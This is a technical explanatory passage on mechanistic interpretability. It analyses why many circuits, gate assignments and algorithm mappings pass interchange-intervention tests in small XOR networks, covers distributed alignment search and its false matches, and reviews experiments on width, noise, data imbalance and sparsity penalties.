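
Méloux and colleagues test only two algorithms on the XOR network from their main text, the one with 85 perfect circuits, and find 159 perfect minimal mappings. Other algorithms might have added more, so 159 is a lower bound for this network.

The number can be this large even if each step has fewer than a dozen possible locations. If we score the steps separately, any group that works for one step can pair with any non-overlapping group that works for the other. Ten groups for OR and eight for AND could give up to 80 mappings, about the average for the two algorithms.

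When all 56 formulas are tested on the network in the appendix, only four have any perfect mapping. Those four have 12 perfect minimal mappings between them. The interventions therefore rule out most of the candidates but leave more than one. Some of the 56 formulas differ from one another only by a negation, so the four remaining formulas may not represent four different computations.

The circuit-first search of the appendix network produced 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 gate assignments. The 12 mappings are far fewer, but the two totals count different things. A gate assignment specifies a gate for every neuron in a circuit, while a mapping only has to place the few steps in its formula. The 12 are equally hard to compare with the 159, because both the networks and the lists of formulas differ.

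### How two neurons can each pass as OR

One result for the appendix network seems to conflict with the hand-built example. Two neurons in its first hidden layer, (1,0) and (1,2), each pass the test for OR on their own. In the hand-built network, h1 fails that test because h3 still carries OR after the intervention. We might expect each of the two trained neurons to make the other fail in the same way. Méloux and colleagues do not discuss why this doesn't happen.

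The third neuron in the layer, (1,1), explains it. Consider two interventions, with P = a OR b and Q = a AND b as before:

- The base is (0,0), and neuron (1,0) takes its value from (0,1). P becomes 1, so the output must be 1.
- The base is (0,1), and neuron (1,2) takes its value from (0,0). P becomes 0, so the output must be 0.

After either intervention, neuron (1,0) has its activation from (0,1) and neuron (1,2) has its activation from (0,0). If neuron (1,1) also had the same activation after both, the rest of the network would receive identical numbers and give the same output. The outputs differ, so neuron (1,1) must have different activations on (0,0) and (0,1). AND is 0 on both inputs, so if this neuron stands for AND, its activation contains more information than the value of AND.

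A small change to the hand-built network produces the same effect. Let h2 output a + b instead of a bit, and let the output fire when h1 + h3 − h2 is at least 0.5.

| Input | h1 | h2 | h3 | h1 + h3 − h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) or (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The network still computes XOR, and h2 passes as AND on all sixteen pairs if we read 0 and 1 as false and 2 as true. But the two false values have different effects. The output fires with just one active OR neuron when h2 is 0, but needs both when h2 is 1. On the base (0,0), turning on h1 alone therefore changes the output to 1, and on the base (0,1), turning off h1 alone changes it to 0. This is what the algorithm requires, so h1 scores 16/16 as OR, as does h3.

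In this modified network, h1 and h2 no longer form a perfect circuit. With h3 deleted, the sum never rises above 0, so the output is always 0 and the circuit error is 1/2. Both test results are the opposite of those in the original network, so passing either test doesn't guarantee passing the other.

Changing both steps at once reveals the dependence on h2. Suppose P is on h1 and Q is on h2, the base is (0,1), and we copy both values from (0,0). The algorithm returns 0 because P is 0. In the network, h1 and h2 are both 0 but h3 is still 1, so the output fires. This mapping fails for nine of the 64 combinations of a base and two sources. It never fails if P is on h1 and h3 together.

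The minimality rule selects the wrong mappings here. When one step is changed at a time, h1 alone, h3 alone and the pair all pass as OR. The rule keeps h1 and h3 as separate mappings and drops the pair, because the pair contains smaller groups that also pass. But only the pair still passes when both steps change. If neuron (1,1) carries AND in the trained network, neurons (1,0) and (1,2) likewise cannot pass separately as OR when one step changes and also pass when both do.

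### Replacing enumeration with gradient descent

Larger networks have too many groups of neurons to try them all. One layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has 768 neurons at each position in the text, and these have about 10²³¹ subsets. Enumeration can also miss the right answer because a step in the algorithm may correspond to a combination of activations that no group of neurons isolates.

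Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, address both problems with distributed alignment search (DAS). They illustrate the second problem with a tiny network that computes a AND b. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

$$h_1 = a\cos 20^\circ - b\sin 20^\circ \qquad h_2 = a\sin 20^\circ + b\cos 20^\circ$$

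The network answers "true" when h1 + h2 is above 1.8. Suppose we claim that h1 carries a, and test it with (0,1) as the base and (1,1) as the source. Changing a to 1 should make the answer "true". But h1 is about 0.60 on the source and h2 is about 0.94 on the base. They add up to 1.54, so the network still answers "false".

If we rotate the two activations back by 20 degrees before the swap, the first coordinate is exactly a and the second is exactly b. Swapping the first coordinate gives (1,1). Rotating forward again gives h1 ≈ 0.60 and h2 ≈ 1.28, which add to 1.88, so the network outputs "true". The network does represent a and b separately, but along directions that each combine both neurons.

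DAS looks for such a rotation by gradient descent, the method that also trains networks. The steps are:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer, and the number of rotated coordinates for each step.
2. Start with some rotation and run interchange interventions in the rotated coordinates.
3. Measure how far the network's outputs are from those of the algorithm.
4. Adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the difference, and repeat.

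Only the rotation changes, while the network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed. In the original version, researchers also had to try different numbers of coordinates by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces Boundless DAS, which learns those numbers along with the rotation.

Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a trained network that compares two pairs of objects and outputs true if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm with one step for each pair reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer. A search that tried only groups of neighbouring neurons reached 0.60. The neuron-aligned mapping closest to the one DAS had learned scored 0.73, so the search missed a better placement even among those that don't mix neurons. An alternative algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object and leaves everything else to the final step, never rose much above 0.5, about the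 level of guessing.

Their experiment on BERT shows that a perfect score can leave the algorithm in doubt. They used a version trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. DAS found a perfect match for a step that records whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "animal". But a second rotation split those coordinates almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity, so the coordinates stored the words themselves rather than a judgement about them. In the network that compares pairs of objects, a similar attempt to split the equality step failed.

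DAS is also not exhaustive, as enumeration is. Each run returns one rotation, so it does not count the alternatives, and a low score may only mean that gradient descent got stuck. Its greater flexibility also makes false matches easier to find. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained random networks that could not do the task. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

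Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a false match that needs only a rotation. Imagine a language model that chooses between "is" and "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. Add one neuron that records the subject's gender and has no outgoing connections, so that it cannot affect anything. Let g be its activation, and let n be the coordinate that controls the verb. DAS may choose a direction halfway between them and copy (g + n)/√2 from the source, while keeping the perpendicular coordinate (n − g)/√2 from the base. If both subjects are singular, so that n is the same for both, undoing the rotation gives

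$$n_{\text{new}} = n + \frac{g_{\text{source}} - g_{\text{base}}}{2}$$

Changing the gender now changes the verb coordinate, although the model never uses the gender neuron. With a large enough difference in g, replacing "man" with "woman" can change "is" to "are". Sutter and colleagues also found such features in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that a high intervention score is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient. Earlier work by Sutter and others showed that unrestricted nonlinear maps can match any algorithm to any network.

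### Where the candidate algorithms come from

DAS replaces the search for locations, but it still needs an algorithm to test. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues noted that the field had no systematic way to choose candidate algorithms. For two-bit logic, they could list formulas up to a fixed depth. For language models, researchers mostly tested algorithms they had thought of themselves.

Researchers have since automated parts of this choice, but none of their methods works for networks and tasks in general. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) still describes the usual practice as an expert proposing a model and then testing it.

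Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, use the failures of one candidate to suggest the next. They trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, on the logic task (A AND B) OR C. This formula is equivalent to (A OR C) AND (B OR C), and the training data did not favour either one.

Li and colleagues began with a hypothesis that contained only the final answer. DAS found an early location where this variable had an IIA of about 0.78. They then linked two inputs if swapping activations between them had the predicted effect in both directions, and looked for a large set of inputs in which nearly every pair was linked. In the set they found, A AND B was almost always false. When A AND B is false, the final answer equals C, so a location that carries only C can be mistaken for one that carries the answer. This suggested that the hypothesis was missing the step A AND B.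 Repeating the procedure on that step separated A from B.

Li and colleagues conclude that the model uses (A AND B) OR C and not the equivalent formula (A OR C) AND (B OR C). The recovered steps are good evidence that the model carries A AND B. They are weaker evidence against the second formula, because the XOR results show that several formulas can pass in one network. Ruling it out requires searching just as carefully for its own steps, A OR C and B OR C. Li and colleagues describe their method as a structured program search that depends on a task already specified, and they mostly tested hypotheses with a single variable.

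*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) takes a related approach, combining several imperfect algorithms and using each on the inputs where it fits. This can improve the overall match, but someone still has to supply the algorithms.

Other methods write programs automatically. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026), a language model proposes programs for individual attention heads, the components that determine which parts of a text a model draws on at each position. The method ranks the programs by how well they fit each head, and the best ones can replace the heads in the running model. It handles one head at a time, however, and considers only the programs the language model proposes. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts whole Python programs, but from a transformer designed to make that possible.

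Saulus and colleagues try to learn the algorithm's variables from measurements of the network, because listing candidates requires understanding the task in advance. People can propose steps for two-digit addition because they know how to add, but they have no such list for a network that predicts how proteins fold. Saulus and colleagues assume that many neurons share the same causes and effects, so that a small number of hidden factors can summarise how the neurons influence one another. They prove that these factors are unique, apart from simple relabelling, if each factor also has some neurons linked to it alone. A trained network need not satisfy these assumptions, in which case the proof does not apply.

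## Experiments on size, tasks and training: what changes the counts

The two XOR networks described so far could be unusual, so Méloux and colleagues trained many more networks, varying one condition at a time. Each network takes two bits and has two hidden layers of k neurons and one output for each of the n gates it must learn, a shape written as (2, k, k, n). The target gates are AND, OR, XOR and IMP ("a implies b"). They stopped training when the mean squared error between the outputs and the right answers fell below n × 0.001, then ran both searches on the trained network. Most of the experiments use k = 3 and n = 1.

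Networks of this size, trained without noise, have on average 52.3 perfect circuits, 107,000 gate assignments and 9.86 perfect minimal mappings. The appendix network is close to these averages, with 59 circuits, 114,230 gate assignments and 12 mappings. The main-text network has 159 perfect minimal mappings for only two algorithms, which is about sixteen times the average number of mappings, so its count is not typical of networks this size.

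### Wider layers

Méloux and colleagues thought that greater width might either raise or lower the count. A wider network contains more candidates, so more of them might pass. But it also has more neurons than the task needs, so a small part of it might perform the whole task, leaving fewer explanations.

As k increased from 2 to 5, the trained networks' median number of gate assignments grew from 38 to 910,000, and their median number of perfect minimal mappings grew from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect minimal mapping, and none had exactly one gate assignment.

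The circuit-first totals are lower bounds because the search skipped dense circuits. It tested only circuits with a sparsity above 0.3, those that leave out more than 30% of the network's components. A lower cutoff would have made the search unmanageable at these sizes. The hand-built XOR network has nine connections, so this cutoff would admit only circuits with six connections or fewer, including two of the nine perfect circuits.

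If we count only connections as components, a circuit in a network with k = 3 may keep at most 12 of the 18 connections. About two thirds of the 10,647 distinct circuits meet this limit. The excluded circuits are the densest and have the most gate assignments, so the totals for gate assignments are further below the true values than the totals for circuits.

The medians also leave out every network in which the search found nothing. The search can find no circuit even though the whole network is always a perfect circuit of itself, because the whole network is too dense to pass the cutoff. It can find no perfect mapping if none of the listed formulas matches the way the network computes its gate. Such a network has no accepted explanation, which is a different failure from having too many.

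This omission could distort the comparison between narrow and wide networks. When k = 2, a circuit that computes XOR from two first-layer gates needs at least seven of the ten connections: four into the first layer, two into the second and one into the output. It leaves out exactly 30%, so it does not qualify on a strict reading of the rule. The median of 38 may then come mostly from networks that learned easier gates, while the medians at larger widths include XOR networks. Part of the rise could come from this difference in tasks.

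### How fast the search space grows

A network of shape (2, k, k, 1) has 2k connections into the first hidden layer, k² between the hidden layers and k into the output, or k² + 3k in total. The number of edge masks is therefore

$$2^{k^2+3k}$$

The table also gives the number of distinct circuits after merging duplicate masks, and the number of ways to place a two-step algorithm on non-overlapping groups of hidden neurons.

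| k | Connections | Edge masks | Distinct circuits | Placements of two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 99 | 50 |
| 3 | 18 | 262,144 | 10,647 | 602 |
| 4 | 28 | about 268 million | about 4.5 million | 6,050 |
| 5 | 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 7.3 billion | 57,002 |

As k rises from 2 to 5, the number of edge masks grows about a billionfold, the number of distinct circuits about 74-millionfold, and the median number of gate assignments only about 24,000-fold. In the algorithm-first search, the number of placements grows 1,140-fold and the number of perfect minimal mappings about 460-fold.

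The 910,000 are gate assignments, and one circuit can have thousands of them, so dividing 910,000 by 1.1 trillion does not give a pass rate. If each assignment belonged to a different circuit, about one in 8,000 of the 7.3 billion distinct circuits would have passed and received a reading, so that is the upper limit. At k = 2, a network with just one such circuit has a rate of 1 in 99. Leaving aside the dense circuits that the search skipped, a typical wide network therefore has a much lower pass rate than any narrow network in the comparison, but it has so many more candidates that the total can still rise.

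These medians do not show whether wide networks have more perfect circuits or only more ways to read each circuit as gates. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* finds that the number of equivalent circuits also increases with width, so the growth does not come only from more readings of each circuit.

### Why spare neurons add explanations

Extra neurons need not reduce the number of explanations that fit, as a small change to the hand-built network shows. Suppose we add a fourth hidden neuron with a threshold too high for it ever to fire. A circuit can include both of the neuron's inputs, only one of them, or leave the neuron out. The output is the same in all four cases, so the nine perfect circuits become 36. The algorithm-first count stays at one because the minimality rule drops any mapping that includes the idle neuron.

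Extra working neurons have a similar effect. If the network has m copies of the OR neuron, and the output weight of the AND neuron is −m, then each input must reach at least one copy. There are 2ᵐ − 1 ways to arrange this for a and as many for b, so the number of perfect circuits is

$$(2^m - 1)^2$$

One copy gives 1 perfect circuit, two give 9 and three give 49. The algorithm with P = a OR b and Q = a AND b still has exactly one perfect mapping, which places P on all the copies together.

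Exact copies and idle neurons can therefore explain a rise in circuits, but not the rise in mappings that Méloux and colleagues found in trained networks. Those networks have a second hidden layer, which can carry a step forward, giving it another location. Their activations also take more than two values, which can let a single neuron count as OR even when another neuron also carries OR, as happened in the modified hand-built network.

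*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), a study of circuits in language models, gives a more general reason to expect many circuits in large networks. It treats the quantity that decides the model's answer as a sum of contributions from separate connections. Different sets of connections can have almost the same sum, and they give the same answer if small differences in the sum don't affect it.

Such coincidences become unavoidable as the number of connections grows. Suppose 20 connections each contribute between 0 and 1. They have 2²⁰, or about a million, subsets, and the contributions in each subset add up to between 0 and 20. If that range is divided into 2,000 intervals of width 0.01, some interval must contain the sums of at least 525 subsets. With 30 connections there are 3,000 intervals but about a billion subsets, so some interval must contain the sums of more than 357,000 subsets.

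This count alone does not prove that any of those subsets is a perfect circuit. The crowded interval might be far from the whole network's sum, and a circuit has to match the network on every input, not just one. The contributions also add up only if the network behaves almost linearly, which *All Circuits Lead to Rome* has to assume. In a small network, deleting a connection can push a neuron across its threshold and change what the other connections contribute.

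### Which gate the network learns

Méloux and colleagues also compared target gates, using 100 networks with k = 3 that each learned AND, OR, XOR or IMP. They plot the counts for each gate but report no statistical test of the differences.

The hand-built network shows how much the target function could matter. Changing the output weight of h2, the AND neuron, from −2 to +2 makes the network compute OR, an easier function, instead of XOR. The neurons and candidate circuits stay the same. A perfect circuit still has to connect each input to at least one of h1 and h3, which it can do in nine ways. But h2 can no longer cause an error, so all four of its options work, and the number of perfect circuits rises from 9 to 36.

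### Several gates at once

Méloux and colleagues expected a network that must compute several functions to use its activations more efficiently, and thought it might rely on a smaller part of itself for each function. They kept k at 3 and trained networks on one to six gates in parallel, drawn without repetition from AND, OR, XOR, IMP and their four negations. The gates shared the two inputs and the hidden layers, but each had its own output neuron.

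In both searches, the number of explanations per gate fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, but did not change significantly beyond that. However many outputs the network has, the connections relevant to any one gate are the 15 that lead into the hidden layers and the 3 that lead into that gate's output, so the fall is not due to a smaller search space.

Suppose a second output in the hand-built network needs h3 for some other function, so that h3 no longer computes OR or feeds the XOR output. Then only h1 and h2, each with both inputs, can produce XOR, and the number of perfect circuits falls from nine to one.

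The levelling-off may have a simple algebraic cause. If we treat the gates' outputs as numbers, NAND is 1 − AND, and XOR is OR − AND. All eight gates on the list can be written as weighted sums of AND, OR, IMP and a constant. An output neuron that takes a weighted sum can therefore compute any of the eight once the last hidden layer supports those three. A fifth or sixth gate will often require nothing new from the hidden layers, so adding it should do little to reduce their redundancy.

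*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* found that task complexity strongly predicted non-uniqueness, but this result is harder to interpret. As tasks became simpler, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway, with increasingly redundant circuits.

Whether simpler tasks make explanations more unique therefore depends on what is counted. The simplest tasks come closest to a unique explanation when causal pathways are counted, but they also have the most redundant circuits. The multi-gate experiment did not count pathways, so only the finding about circuits can be compared with it. Both studies found that more circuits pass the test when the task is less demanding. The agreement is only rough, because learning more gates is just one way to make a task more complex. Another is to learn a harder function, such as XOR instead of OR.

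*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) examined 3,400 recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry information forward from each step to the next. The networks were trained on four tasks from neuroscience, including storing bits in memory and tracking a position from movements. Those trained on more complex versions of a task resembled one another more closely in how their activity changed over time. This makes it more plausible that demanding tasks constrain what networks learn, but it doesn't show how many explanations fit any one network. A hundred networks could all learn the same solution and each still contain many perfect circuits, or each could have a single perfect circuit that differs from all the others.

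### Longer training and no training

The surplus explanations are unlikely to come from networks that have only roughly learned their gate, even though training stops before the error reaches zero. The usual cutoff is a mean squared error below 0.001. If the four inputs are equally common and free of noise, this means that the four squared errors add up to less than 0.004. No output can then be more than about 0.063 from its target of 0 or 1, so rounding it always gives the right answer.

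Méloux and colleagues tested the suspicion by varying the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.000001. In the algorithm-first search, slightly but significantly fewer algorithms passed when the cutoff was 0.00001 or lower, while the number of mappings per algorithm did not change. In the circuit-first search, only the loosest cutoff made a difference. Networks whose training stopped at 0.1 had significantly fewer perfect circuits and fewer gate assignments per circuit than the others.

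That last difference counts against the suspicion, since the least trained networks had the fewest explanations. Those networks are also not quite comparable with the rest. With a cutoff of 0.1, the four squared errors can add up to almost 0.4, and an error of 0.5 on one input, enough to make the answer wrong, adds only 0.25. A network can therefore stop training while it still gets one of the four inputs wrong. This is impossible at cutoffs of 0.01 and below, where longer training did not significantly reduce the circuit-first counts.

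Some networks compute a gate without training, because their random starting weights happen to produce the right outputs. Méloux and colleagues found several explanations in such networks too, so training cannot be the only source of the surplus. A perfect circuit in a random network that computes OR is real, since the network does compute OR, but nothing in the network's history favoured one algorithm over another. Explanations pass the tests in these networks just as they do in trained ones, so passing is no evidence that training has built a particular mechanism.

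### Noisy inputs

Training on noisy inputs might remove fragile explanations, because the network must give the right answer for a whole range of values around 0 and 1. Méloux and colleagues compared networks trained on exact bits with networks trained on bits plus Gaussian noise. Their main text includes noise in the basic design, but this comparison uses the noise-free version as its baseline. The p-values give the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if noise had no effect on the average.

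| Average per network | Without noise | With noise | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms with a perfect mapping | 2.70 | 2.56 | 0.766 |
| Perfect minimal mappings per algorithm | 2.84 | 3.05 | 0.617 |
| Perfect minimal mappings in total | 9.86 | 9.89 | 0.959 |
| Perfect circuits | 52.3 | 28.6 | < 0.001 |
| Gate assignments per circuit | 2,270 | 16,400 | < 0.001 |
| Gate assignments in total | 107,000 | 285,000 | < 0.001 |

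Noise made no detectable difference to the algorithm-first results. In the circuit-first search, it removed almost half of the perfect circuits but multiplied the number of gate assignments per circuit by about seven, so the total number of assignments rose to more than two and a half times its value without noise. Noise therefore appears to bring explanations closer to unique only if one counts circuits and ignores their gate assignments.

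Noise may have eliminated mainly small circuits. Larger circuits have far more gate assignments each, so even a modest shift towards them could produce this pattern. The averages also suggest large differences between networks. Multiplying 28.6 circuits by 16,400 gate assignments per circuit gives about 469,000, far more than the actual average of 285,000. This happens when networks with fewer circuits tend to have more gate assignments per circuit, because the 16,400 average weights every network equally, however few circuits it has.

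### Unequal training data

The four inputs normally appear equally often in training. To see whether this matters, Méloux and colleagues trained 100 networks with k = 3 on randomly skewed mixtures. They drew four random numbers for each network and used them as the relative frequencies of the four inputs. They then measured the balance of the mixture by its entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

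where $p_i$ is the share of input i. The entropy is 2 bits when all four inputs are equally common and falls as the mixture becomes less balanced. If one input makes up 85% of the data and the others 5% each, it is about 0.85 bits. The mixtures in the experiment ranged from 0.8 to 2.0 bits.

A linear fit showed no significant relation between entropy and any of the algorithm-first counts. In the circuit-first counts, however, less balanced data was associated with more perfect circuits and more gate assignments in total, but fewer gate assignments per circuit.

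The direction of these effects is more credible than their size. The fitted line for perfect circuits is 556 − 326·H. It gives about 295 circuits at H = 0.8 bits, but −96 at 2 bits, which is impossible. The line for total gate assignments gives 19,000 at 2 bits, but the noise-free networks in the previous comparison averaged 107,000. The relation is evidently not a straight line, so we can't use the slope to estimate how many circuits a given amount of imbalance adds.

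In the circuit-first counts, noise reduced the number of circuits and increased the number of readings per circuit, while imbalance did the opposite. The algorithm-first counts stayed almost the same in both experiments. The results of the algorithm-first search therefore depend less on these details of the training data, though that does not make the search more reliable.

### Penalties that encourage sparsity

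If spare neurons are part of the problem, one could try to train networks that have fewer of them. L1 regularisation does this by adding a penalty to the training error:

$$\text{loss} = \text{error} + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

The sum runs over the network's weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Weights that do little to reduce the error shrink towards zero.

For one common type of neuron, this penalty does discourage exact copies. A ReLU neuron outputs the sum it receives if the sum is positive, and 0 otherwise. Suppose it has one input weight u and one output weight v, both positive, and ignore the constants. Its effect on the output then depends only on the product uv. If that product must equal p, the penalty u + v is smallest when both weights are √p, for a total of 2√p. Two identical neurons with the same combined effect need a product of p/2 each, so their combined penalty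 is at least 4√(p/2), or about 2.83√p, which is 41% more than the minimum for one neuron.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* found only a weak correlation between methods such as L1 regularisation and circuit uniqueness. A penalty can remove identical neurons but leave different ones that can stand in for one another, so the network can still be redundant.

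The study found an equally weak relation for orthogonalisation, which pushes the weight vectors of different neurons towards right angles so that the neurons respond to different things. The hand-built network suggests that this method may not distinguish spare neurons from needed ones. The spare neuron h3 has the same input weights as h1, but so does h2, the AND neuron, which XOR needs and which differs only in its threshold. A method that compares input weights would therefore push h1 away from h2 as strongly as from h3.

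Sparsity can make explanations smaller. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) trained MLPs on several tasks at once, then removed parts of each network (ablation) to find which ones supported each function. Without L1 regularisation, these parts were large and diffuse, and they did not fully preserve the functions they were supposed to support. In the later layers, the effect of the L1 penalty grew as its strength increased from 0 to 5, then levelled off at 10. The first layer did not respond as steadily, perhaps because all the tasks use the same inputs and can share early features.

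A compact part of the network is easier to interpret than a diffuse one, but the experiment looked for one part supporting each function and did not count the alternatives.

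## Inspecting the lists: how many of the explanations are different

Méloux and colleagues count every entry on a list as a separate explanation in their totals. They do not print the lists for the main-text network, but for the appendix network they print all 12 perfect minimal mappings and the 24 gate assignments of one circuit. Both lists are short enough to compare entry by entry. Méloux and colleagues do not make this comparison, so the groupings and intervention results below are new calculations from their printed entries and definitions.

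### What counts as incompatible

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they share a goal and a way of simplifying the network but propose different computational abstractions, meaning a different algorithm or a different mapping. The goal must be shared because explanations with different goals can both be true, such as an account of what a network computes and an account of how its neurons compute it. All the explanations in these experiments have the same goal and are expressed in logic gates.

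Two explanations can conflict by proposing different algorithms for the same behaviour or by placing the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The authors argue that either difference implies different internal representations and different causal pathways from inputs to outputs, so they describe most of the explanations for the network in their main text as incompatible.

The obvious objection is that two explanations can be written differently and still make the same claim about the network.

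### The 12 mappings

The mappings use three neurons in the first hidden layer and two in the second. The paper labels them (1,0), (1,1), (1,2), (2,0) and (2,1). Those labels look like inputs, so call them n0, n1, n2, m0 and m1. Four formulas have perfect minimal mappings:

| Formula | Written out | Mappings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NOT (a AND b) AND (a OR b) | 2 |
| 2 | NOT ((a AND b) OR NOT (a OR b)) | 2 |
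| 39 | NOT ((a AND b) OR NOT (a OR b)) AND (a OR b) | 4 |
| 40 | NOT (((a AND b) OR NOT (a OR b)) OR NOT (a OR b)) | 4 |

By De Morgan's law, NOT (X OR Y) equals (NOT X) AND (NOT Y). If X is "a AND b" and Y is "NOT (a OR b)", the law turns formula 2 into formula 1. The two formulas also map to the same neurons, with every label negated. Formula 1 puts OR on n0 or n2 and NAND on n1, while formula 2 puts NOR on n0 or n2 and AND on n1.

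Negating a label cannot change the IIA, because the intervention still copies the same activations in the network, and the bit it copies in the algorithm carries the same information whether we call it OR or NOR. So if a mapping passes, its negated version also passes. Formulas 39 and 40 are a second such pair. If we count negated versions as the same, the four formulas reduce to two and the 12 mappings to six.

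Méloux and colleagues say that their larger experiments exclude trivial variations such as negated gates. For the appendix list, they mention excluding only formulas that differ in the order of their terms, which would explain why the list includes the negated pairs.

Some of the remaining six differ only by exchanging neurons that play the same role. Formula 1 has two mappings because OR can go on n0 or n2. Formula 39 uses OR twice, once inside the brackets and once at the end. Its four mappings put these two steps on n0 and n2 in either order, and the bracketed result on m0 or m1. If we ignore such exchanges, each formula has one mapping.

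An exchange is a bigger difference than a negation, because it changes which neuron does what. But we cannot tell the order of the two OR steps in formula 39 from the IIA, because changing either step alone has the same effect in the algorithm. In both cases, the output is 1 only if the base has exactly one 1 and the source is not (0,0). To find the order, we have to control two neurons at once. If m0 carries the bracketed result, we can take (0,1) as the base, hold m0 at its value for that input, and give n2 its activation from (0,0). The output should then fall to 0 if n2 carries the final OR. If n2 carries the inner OR, it can affect the output only through m0, which is fixed, so the output should stay at 1.

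### Two formulas that cannot both pass

The bracketed part of formula 39 is formula 2, which already computes XOR. The final step checks again that at least one input is 1. This check never changes the answer in an ordinary run, but it changes what should happen under an intervention.

Suppose the base is (0,0) and n0 takes its activation from (0,1). If n0 carries the OR in formula 1, the OR becomes 1 and the NAND is already 1, so the output must become 1. In formula 39, n0 carries one of the two OR steps and n2 carries the other. The OR on n2 is still 0, so the output must stay at 0.

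The network can produce only one output in this run, so a mapping of formula 1 that uses n0 and a mapping of formula 39 cannot both have an IIA of 1. The same argument applies to n2. Yet the appendix lists all of these mappings as valid. Either some entries are wrong, or the search program used a different test from the one defined in the paper.

The hand-built network shows that the difference between the formulas reflects a real difference in how a network can compute XOR. If we raise its output threshold from 0.5 to 1.5, the network still computes XOR, because the sum h1 + h3 − 2·h2 is 0, 2, 2 and 0 on the four inputs. But both OR neurons, h1 and h3, must now be on for the network to output 1. Turning on h1 alone when the base is (0,0) gives a sum of only 1, which is too low, so h1 passes as an OR step in formula 39 and fails in formula 1. The repeated check describes a network that needs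 both copies of OR.

Under the printed definition, at most one of the two algorithms fits the appendix network. If formula 1 fits, it has at most two mappings, and if formula 39 fits, it has at most four. The algorithm's location may still not be unique, but this list is no longer evidence that several different algorithms fit one network. Several may still fit each of the other networks, whose mappings the paper does not print. The argument that n1 must carry more information than the value of AND also depends on formula 1 being the one that fits.

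### The 24 gate assignments

In half of the 24 assignments, the first-layer neuron u1 is a NAND gate and u2 is a NOR gate. In the other half, the gates are swapped. Both neurons feed v1 and v2 in the second layer.

Many assignments differ only on combinations of bits that no input produces. For example, if u1 is NAND and u2 is NOR, the pair (u1, u2) is never (0,1). The next gate can output either 0 or 1 for that row of its truth table, so the search finds two gates that fit. In general, 2ᵐ gates fit a neuron with m missing combinations.

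We can remove this effect by grouping assignments that give every neuron the same bit on every input. The first 12 then form three groups:

| Assignments | v1 computes | v2 computes | Possible output gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | XNOR | NAND | "not v1"; "v2 and not v1" |
| 5–8 | XNOR | XOR | "v1 implies v2"; "not v1"; "v2"; "v2 and not v1" |
| 9–12 | AND | XOR | "v2"; "v2 and not v1" |

The other 12 assignments form three matching groups with u1 and u2 exchanged, so the 24 assignments contain six patterns of bits. Including the XOR and XNOR gates that the printed list leaves out raises the number of assignments to 64 but adds no new patterns.

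Twelve of the 24 assignments give the same formula when written out, although the paper says that each leads to a different explanation of the network. The formula is the roundabout version of "at least one, but not both" that the paper prints for assignment 1. In assignments 1, 3 and 6, for instance, the output is interpreted as "not v1", and v1 has the same gate. They differ only in the gate for v2, which the output does not depend on. Assignments 7, 9 and 11 give the same formula using v2 instead of v1.

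### An intervention that separates two assignments

Assignments 1 and 2 belong to the same group and differ only at the output, which is "not v1" in assignment 1 and "v2 and not v1" in assignment 2. These two gates disagree only when v1 and v2 are both 0. No input produces that combination, but an interchange intervention can.

| Run | v1 | v2 | "not v1" | "v2 and not v1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (0,0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
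| Input (0,1) or (1,0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input (1,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base (1,1), v1 taken from (0,1) | 0 | 0 | **1** | **0** |

In the last run the two assignments predict opposite outputs, so at least one must fail. Méloux and colleagues do not report such a run, because their circuit-first search uses only ordinary inputs.

Another intervention divides the whole list in two. It uses (0,0) as the base and gives u1 its activation from (0,1). If u1 is a NAND gate, its bit is 1 on both inputs, so the output should stay at 0. If u1 is a NOR gate, its bit drops from 1 to 0. The pair (u1, u2) is then (0,1), which in this reading is the pair that the mixed inputs produce, so the output should become 1. Twelve assignments predict 0 and the other 12 predict 1, so one run of the circuit would eliminate at least half the list.

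The three groups within a half cannot all be right either. When the base is (0,0) and v2 is taken from (0,1), assignments 1–4 have v1 and v2 both at 1 and predict an output of 0, while assignments 9–12 have v1 at 0 and v2 at 1 and predict 1.

The total number of gate assignments therefore includes both redescriptions, which no test could separate or needs to, and rival hypotheses, which the search never tested against each other. Dividing the full total of 114,230 by four, the ratio of 24 to six, would not be a sound correction, because this circuit is one of the sparsest and larger circuits may have quite different proportions. The count of 59 perfect circuits is unaffected, since the search counts them before it assigns gates. Different circuits may still share a mechanism, as researchers have found in language models.

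### Whether neurons have only two values

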